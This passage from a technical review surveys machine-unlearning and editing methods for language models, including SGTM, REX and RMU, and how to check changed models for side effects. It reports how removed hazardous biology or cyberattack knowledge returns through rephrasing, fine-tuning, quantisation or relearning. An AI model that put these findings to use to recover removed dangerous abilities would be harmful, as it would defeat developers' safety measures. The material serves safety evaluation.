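| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. Its penalty on general knowledge, which the paper elsewhere gives as 6%, measures how much less the model learned, not extra time per training step. The filters have negative penalties because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained on more general text. SGTM's disadvantage compared with a filter is therefore more than 6%. The original gradient routing had a much larger penalty, and at the end of training it was only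 about as good as the weak filter had been after a fifth of the steps.

The 92 million tokens needed for relearning are about two thirds of the biology text in the training set, so the SGTM model kept little that would speed up relearning. But SGTM was no harder to reverse than the strict filter, which kept all biology articles out of training. The SGTM model also had slightly worse general knowledge when relearning began, which could slow relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped earlier in training, at the same level of general knowledge, its advantage over the weak filter disappeared. The SGTM model even recovered faster at first, which suggests the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

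A single SGTM training run could produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. With the settings in the table, however, the full model is also poor at biology. Its penalty was already 85% before deletion, perhaps because 64 neurons and one head per layer are too few to learn the subject well. With 256 set-aside neurons per layer and fewer restrictions on which weights biology text could change, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. The developer therefore has to choose between a more capable full model and a more thorough removal.

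The developer also has to choose the target before training and recognise a good share of the texts about it. Shilov and colleagues got similar results when they removed military history and warfare instead of biology, but each new target needs a new training run. These models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so the results show only how well they predicted text. After removal, a user can still put the missing information in the prompt.

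### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the unwanted knowledge is entangled with other knowledge, meaning that the two share a lot of structure. This is hard to test in ordinary models, because comparing forget sets changes the data as well as the entanglement, and comparing unlearning methods doesn't vary the entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) compares models that differ in how entangled the unwanted knowledge is, while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. LACUNA instead controlled where a model stores knowledge.

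Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia, again with biology as the target. They used ordinary training at first and SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. Scattering the SGTM steps at random through training would have let absorption separate biology substantially even in the models with few such steps. They used SGTM only to make the models differ, so they didn't delete the set-aside weights afterwards.

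To check that the models differed, they took 1,024 texts from each subject area and averaged the final-layer activations over each text, which gave one point per text. They then measured the separation between the biology points and the points for other subjects in three standard ways. Biology became more separate on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps grew. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form two groups rather than an even series.

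As a control, they also compared subjects related to biology with the remaining subjects, since SGTM had treated the two groups alike. These groups also moved apart, but three to four times less than biology did. Absorption may explain this separation, because medical articles contain unlabelled biology.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology text, especially on tokens that the model predicts confidently, and lowers it on the retain set.
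- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains only on the retain set and rewards the weights for moving away from their original values.
- RMU pushes the activations for biology text in a random direction and holds those for the retain set in place.

The table compares the most disentangled models with the one trained without SGTM, at the point where unlearning had raised the biology loss by 0.4, making perplexity on biology about 1.5 times as high.

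| Method | Damage to retained knowledge | Damage to related subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WGA | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| WDR | about 1.3 times lower, within the margin of error | lower, within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear difference |

The evidence is strongest for WGA, where the model trained without SGTM did worst at every level of forgetting and the other models fell into the same two groups as before. WDR never uses the forget set, which might make it less sensitive to how a model stores biology. RMU's fourfold difference is between two very small numbers, since RMU's damage was on a scale about 100 times smaller than WDR's. The model with 20% SGTM steps was also an exception under RMU, where it did about as well as the most disentangled models.

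Knowledge of related subjects degraded more than the rest of the retained knowledge. These subjects are closest to biology, and none of the methods protected them by training on them. Lower entanglement reduced this damage under WGA but didn't eliminate it.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because SGTM may also change other properties of a model. Localisation and knowledge of biology seem especially likely to matter. The models probably differ in localisation, because SGTM concentrates biology in a few weights. They probably also differ in how well they know biology, given the 85% penalty that Shilov and colleagues measured before deletion. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses relative to its own starting point, but poorly learned knowledge may still be easier to remove. They also trained only one model at each level, so their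 margins of error reflect variation in unlearning but not in training. The experiment is still the most direct evidence so far that a model's structure affects how much damage unlearning does.

### A loss that rewards clusters

SGTM works only if the developer can name the target before training. It would be more convenient to train a network that falls into separate parts anyway and decide later which to delete. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried this by rewarding the network for keeping its connections within clusters. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k clusters and define clusterability as

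C = (sum of W_ij² within clusters) / (sum of all W_ij²).

A matrix with no structure has C = 1/k. An ordinary image classifier split into two clusters reached only 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, which fits the small differences that Filan and colleagues found. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to minimise

task error − λC,

where λ sets the strength of the reward. They assigned neurons to four clusters arbitrarily, since choosing better starting clusters gave no lasting benefit. Computing C takes little time, because it needs only one pass over the weights.

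Networks could often be divided into clusters with little loss of performance. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly even with every component completely divided. But the clusters didn't specialise more than arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks. In an image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising lorries, but the ordinary network had similarly specialised groups. In a version of Gemma with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary model had clusters for particular topics, and the clustered model answered less accurately.

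This result is less surprising given that the formula rewards the network for cutting connections but not for sending different subjects to different clusters, so all four clusters can take part in every task. SGTM, by contrast, uses labels to decide which knowledge goes where.

The clustered image classifier did have smaller circuits. When the researchers removed every connection that a class didn't need, the ordinary network kept on average 61% more weights per class than the clustered one. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights ran between clusters, so cutting those can't account for the difference. A clusterability loss might therefore make a network easier to analyse, even if it doesn't produce a part that an engineer can delete to remove a chosen ability.

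### Unlearning after grokking

Training for much longer is another approach that doesn't require choosing in advance what to remove. In some networks, accuracy on new examples rises sharply long after the network has memorised its training data, which researchers call grokking. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) compared unlearning in CIFAR-10 image classifiers before and after this rise. The images to be unlearned were a share of those from two of the ten classes.

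They found that the gradients from the forget set and the retain set pointed in almost the same direction before grokking, with a cosine of 0.999 in a ResNet, but much less so afterwards, with a cosine of 0.426. A short calculation shows why this could help. If g_F and g_R are the two gradients, a small step η·g_F that raises the loss on the forget set by η‖g_F‖² raises the loss on the retain set by η·g_F·g_R. The damage per unit of forgetting is therefore

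cos(g_F, g_R) · ‖g_R‖/‖g_F‖.

If the gradients have equal length, it falls from nearly 1 to 0.43. This holds only for small steps and for methods that don't also train on the retain set.

The paper compares final accuracies, but the two versions of the network started at different accuracies. Before unlearning, the grokked ResNet classified every training image correctly, while the earlier version scored 79% on the retain set and 86% on the forget set. The table therefore shows the changes in accuracy, calculated from the published scores for a forget set of 15% of the images in the two classes. SCRUB and Fisher forgetting are established unlearning methods for image classifiers, and test accuracy is accuracy on new images.

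| Method | Training stage | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | before grokking | −10.8 | −4.0 | −4.1 |
| Gradient ascent | after | −29.1 | −19.0 | −0.3 |
| SCRUB | before grokking | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| SCRUB | after | −20.5 | −10.3 | +1.2 |
| Fisher forgetting | before grokking | −2.7 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Fisher forgetting | after | −19.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

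Fisher forgetting became far more selective. Gradient ascent lost more accuracy on the retain set for each point of accuracy it removed on the forget set. Accuracy on new images hardly changed, so much of what gradient ascent destroyed was probably memorised detail that didn't help with them.

Lower accuracy on the forget set isn't always better here, either. A network that had never seen the forgotten images would still recognise many of them because it had learned from other images of the same classes, probably about as often as it recognises new images. The grokked network scores about 81% on new images, so its forget-set scores of 79% after SCRUB and 80% after Fisher forgetting may be close to ideal.

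The evidence from language models is weaker. Phi-1.5, a small model, didn't grok as a whole when Liang and Li trained it on facts about fictitious authors, so they compared facts it learned early with facts it learned late. The early facts were easier to remove. But they may simply have been easier to learn, and learning something quickly is different from generalising after a long delay.

Reaching the grokked stage took five to six times as much training. Liang and Li say they use grokking to study which properties help unlearning, and don't recommend it in practice. They report that an optimiser designed to find flatter minima of the loss gave some of the same benefits without the full delay.

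### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Most developers already have a trained model and would rather not start again. Ordinary training seldom gives a mixture-of-experts model an expert for one subject, but a developer can add some later. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduced a method called REX that does this:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Copy them to create eight new experts, and scale down the originals.
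2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and ordinary text can use and change only the original ones. Both train the router, with extra penalties that steer hazardous text towards the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply RMU to the remaining weights to suppress what is left.

Attention and other shared weights stay frozen in step 2, so any hazardous knowledge there remains until step 4 at the earliest.

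Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models, including Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights and Gemma 4 with 26 billion. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, on which guessing scores 25%. Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2%. The table shows its scores after step 2, with and without the new experts and the RMU clean-up.

| | New experts kept | New experts deleted |
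| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the RMU clean-up | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| After the RMU clean-up | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Deleting the experts lowers accuracy by 48.4 points, the paper's headline figure, but only after the RMU clean-up. Before the clean-up, deletion lowers accuracy by 18.9 points. The clean-up alone lowers it by 1.0 point and the two together by 49.4, so the interaction is 49.4 − 18.9 − 1.0 = 29.5 points. This large positive interaction means that the new experts and the original weights each help make up for the loss of the other. REX seems to have copied much of the knowledge into the new experts rather than moved it, and RMU then had to suppress the original. The other two models also had positive interactions.

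Since RMU alone is easy to reverse, the important question is what happens in later training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without life-science material. These are the resulting scores on WMDP-Bio:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, no fine-tuning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
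| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deletion | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Fine-tuning with the new experts attached gives much better protection, apparently because the experts absorb most of what the training would otherwise restore. Only the developer can do this, because the public model doesn't include those experts. The row in which fine-tuning follows deletion is closer to what people who download the model would do, and there Qwen3.5 regained about 60% of what it had lost. Deliberately training the model on hazardous biology could probably recover more.

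REX needs a mixture-of-experts model and a collection of texts about the target, but the developer can choose the target after pretraining. Moving the biology knowledge took about 210 to 270 million tokens of training, plus the clean-up. Before fine-tuning, the reduced models scored 4 to 6 points lower on MMLU than the originals, and more than half of this loss came from the ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions. Removal sometimes also reduced performance on subjects far from the target. When Jin and colleagues removed knowledge of cyberattacks from Gemma 4, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although ordinary fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy.

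## Checking a changed model for side effects

A pruned, edited or unlearned model can pass the test its designers chose and still fail in use. Different kinds of coupling cause different failures, so an engineer needs several checks. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Check | Coupling it can detect | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target in several phrasings | backup components, or a second route to the same knowledge | the old answer returns when the question changes form |
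| Closely related subjects | directions that the target shares with its neighbours | neighbouring facts change or disappear |
| Unrelated abilities | components that everything depends on | scores fall in mathematics, translation or general knowledge |
| Consequences that ought to change | missing coupling between connected facts | the model states the new fact but draws the old conclusion |
| Long free generation | small errors that add up from token to token | a right answer, then repetition or contradiction |
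| The model as deployed | interaction between this change and later ones | old knowledge returns after compression or further training |

### Asking for the target in other ways

The test questions should differ from those used to make the change. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods and found that simply rephrasing the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on "unlearned" questions more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%. Guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so a score below 10% suggests that unlearning suppressed the right answers rather than removing the knowledge behind them.

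The result of a check can also depend on the form of the input. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove knowledge of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits from models that accept both pictures and text. After unlearning with RMU, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions with a picture fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the questions named the subject in words, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model had kept most of the knowledge but could no longer connect it to the pictures.

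### Closely related subjects

Standard locality scores can miss large changes. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B in a single batch. The standard locality score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the edited model's most probable next token matched the original model's on 76.8% of the same questions. The standard score compares only the old answer with the new one, so it doesn't detect a shift towards a third answer.

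Even a test of the top answer can miss a shift in the probabilities beneath it. Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, and an edit changes these to 51% and 49%. The top answer is the same, but a system that samples its answers will now give the other one almost half the time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures such shifts. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, it is

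Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when nothing has changed and about 0.35 in this example. The average after the MEMIT edits was 0.43.

Liu and colleagues varied the strength of MEMIT's protection for old facts by a factor of 10,000. The standard score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while agreement on the top token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. An engineer who relied on the standard score could conclude that the protection hardly matters.

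The usual test on zsRE compares the model's output with the dataset's answers, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored higher on it than the unedited model. This can happen because the test doesn't measure what the model knew before, and the unedited Llama 3 agreed with the dataset's answers on only about a third of the questions. It is better to save the original model's output probabilities on neighbouring questions and compare the changed model's with those. Liu and colleagues did this only for the first token after each question. A change in that token can be harmless, as when the model adds "the" before the same name, so someone should also read a sample of the full answers.

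### Unrelated abilities

General benchmarks can't replace checking neighbouring facts. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with several versions of a fine-tuning method. In one version, 99.7% of the edits succeeded and the average score on five general tests fell only from 62.1 to 60.8, but the model kept only 9.2% of its original predictions on the locality prompts. The complete method, which also preserves the relative probabilities of answers other than the target, raised this to 44.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer, 99.8% of the edits succeeded, but the average score fell to 41.9 and the model kept only 1.9% of its predictions.

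Small differences in general scores need a statistical test. Suppose an engineer asks a model the same 1,000 questions before and after a change:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 170 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. If b answers become wrong and c become right among n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(70 − 0.1) / 1,000,

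or about 0.84 percentage points. The fall of 1.0 point is only 1.2 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.6 points to a fall of 2.6, so the fall isn't clearly real. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of about 1.8 points, because it would ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions. With about 2,700 questions and the same rates of change, a fall of 1.0 point would just reach the usual threshold of significance.

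The fall in accuracy is uncertain, but 70 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the model always chooses its most probable token, repeating the test on the unchanged model should change almost no answers. If the model samples its answers, the engineer can run the test twice on the original model to see how many change by chance.

The changed answers may also cluster in one subject. If 50 of the questions are about chemistry, and 20 of the 40 new errors are among them with no new right answers, accuracy in chemistry has fallen by 40 points even though overall accuracy has barely changed. Anyone who searches many subjects for such a drop should confirm it on new questions, because about one in twenty unaffected subjects will look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

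### Consequences that ought to change

For an edit, the engineer can use questions like those in RippleEdits, whose answers follow from the new fact.

The effects a removal should have depend on its purpose. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples, called untraining, from removing the whole concept that the examples represent. Suppose a company has to delete 100 photographs of cats from a training set that contains 10,000. A model retrained without those 100 would still recognise most of them, so high accuracy on the deleted photographs is compatible with successful untraining. The same accuracy would be a failure if the aim was to remove the model's ability to recognise cats. In that case, the model should be compared with one trained without any photographs of cats.

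Data can also contribute to a general ability. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, consider a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. Even if the model can no longer answer the questions in that dataset, it may have kept a broader mathematical skill it learned from the solutions. Keeping this skill is acceptable only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too. A model that refuses every question doesn't match the retrained model either, because the retrained model would probably get some answers partly right.

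### Letting the model write its own answer

Many editing studies test a model with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of an answer given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Suppose the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" but the edited model would begin with "Illinois". The test records one error and supplies "Massachusetts", and the model then easily predicts "Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, the model scores 75% for an answer it would have got wrong without this help.

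Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much teacher forcing and other testing practices inflate the results. They tested single edits, each meant to correct a model's wrong answer to a question. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama 2 7B under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Teacher forcing accounts for only part of this gap. The table shows results for four of the methods on Llama 3 8B as the researchers made the test more realistic, one step at a time. One of these methods, WISE, stores edits in an added memory module.

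| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Teacher forcing also removed | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Second model also judges the answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Edited model also decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

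Removing teacher forcing lowered the four scores by 8 to 25 points when the added instruction was present. Without the instruction, it lowered them by at most 14 points.

The usual test of an edited model cuts the output to the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model would write next. Edited models usually did worse when the test let them continue until they stopped on their own. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name.

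Tests that require only short answers miss some failures. Most of the additional errors in heavily pruned reasoning models came from long outputs that never ended. The check should therefore include tasks as long as those the model will face in use, and score the whole output.

### Testing the version that people will use

Developers often quantise a model before releasing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. In a common scheme, each block of weights has a step size

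Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits, and every weight moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.33 to 0.31. Both values round to 0.3, so quantisation undoes the change. At 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantising a model can restore knowledge it was supposed to lose. With unlearning methods that also protect other knowledge, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. These methods change the weights very little to avoid side effects, so rounding the weights can easily erase the changes.

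Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a rise from about 13% to 54% on a set of BBC news articles. They attribute it to the curvature of the loss, arguing that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the new weights, so a small disturbance can undo it. Their results also seem to support the rounding explanation. After one form of gradient ascent, quantisation raised the score on forgotten knowledge from 28.9 to 50.1 and the score on retained knowledge from 34.2 to 47.7. A partial return to the original weights would raise both scores, whereas random disturbances would be unlikely to improve retained knowledge.

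Quantisation restores less of the forgotten knowledge with some newer unlearning methods. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantisation raised the score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, which was still below the 35.4 of a quantised model retrained without the articles. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit quantisation reduced general ability somewhat.

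A low score after quantisation can also mean that the model is ruined. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that plain gradient ascent seemed to achieve nearly complete forgetting even at 4 bits, but only because the model had lost almost all its useful abilities. An engineer should repeat all the checks, including those for unrelated abilities, on the quantised model and again after any fine-tuning planned before release.

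### Removed or only suppressed

A relearning test trains the changed model a little further to see whether lost knowledge returns. Training on the missing facts can be misleading, because the model may learn them again from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by dividing the facts into two groups that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of different historical events. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. If facts in the second group return, they must still have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't supply them.

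For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested that had largely preserved the model's other abilities. That figure includes correct guesses. If a model originally scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that is a score of 53%, which is about 79% of its original advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Even allowing for guesses, most of the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

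Doshi and Stickland found that training a model on unrelated data could almost completely restore its performance on suppressed knowledge. A developer who suppresses knowledge and then fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose could therefore bring that knowledge back by accident.

The best comparison is a model that never learned the facts, given the same retraining. The SGTM model, for example, needed about as much biology text to relearn the subject as a model trained on strictly filtered data did. If the changed model recovers faster than this control, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. Failure to recover is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because some methods only slow further training, and a longer or different attempt might still succeed. Data that leaks after retraining, as it did from several models in the LACUNA experiments, is more conclusive evidence that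 the knowledge remained.

### Why planted facts flatter a method

Researchers often fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. This is convenient because they know exactly what the model learned and can easily train a comparison model without those facts. But fine-tuned knowledge seems to be much easier to remove than pretrained knowledge.

In October 2026, Chew and colleagues compared how models unlearn planted and pretrained knowledge. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the invented subjects to two models by fine-tuning. With the same unlearning method and settings, the planted knowledge dropped sharply during the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when the researchers averaged over eight methods, partly because some barely removed anything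 and others ruined the model. They planted and removed the facts with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

Planted facts have an obvious solution with no side effects, which is to return to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such starting point. Chew and colleagues prove that removing it must cost at least

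μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

in performance on other knowledge, under certain assumptions. Here γ is how far the score on the target has to fall, and K is the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights have to move by at least γ/K. The constant μ measures how steeply other knowledge deteriorates as the weights move, and ε₀ limits how much it could improve at first. If γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 4 and ε₀ = 0.2, the cost is at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

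The proof assumes that every movement of the weights carries this growing penalty. This rules out a direction that affects only the target, so the proof assumes the entanglement it is meant to explain. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is strong. The experimental difference doesn't depend on that assumption, and it fits earlier results from Deeb and Roger, which suggested that tests on fine-tuned facts overestimate how well unlearning withstands retraining. Success on planted facts is a reason to test a method on real knowledge, but the decision to use the method should rest on that second test.

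### Accepting, repeating or abandoning a change

Before making the change, the engineer should decide how well it has to work on the target and how much damage is tolerable on each of the other checks. The results for the version that people will use then lead to one of three decisions:

- Accept the change if it reaches the target in every phrasing tested and the whole confidence interval for each side effect lies within its limit. If the aim is to stop people from recovering knowledge, the changed model should also relearn it no faster than a model that never had it.
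- Repeat the test with more questions if a confidence interval crosses its limit. Repeat the change itself if a failure has a likely remedy, such as adding a missing language to the forget set. Each new attempt should start from the original weights, and the final version needs questions that played no part in choosing it.
- Abandon the change if every version that reaches the target causes damage clearly beyond a limit, or if knowledge that has to be gone keeps coming back.

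In the example with 1,000 questions, the interval ran from a rise of 0.6 points to a fall of 2.6. The change would pass this check if the limit were a fall of 3 points, but with a limit of 2 points the engineer would need more questions before deciding.
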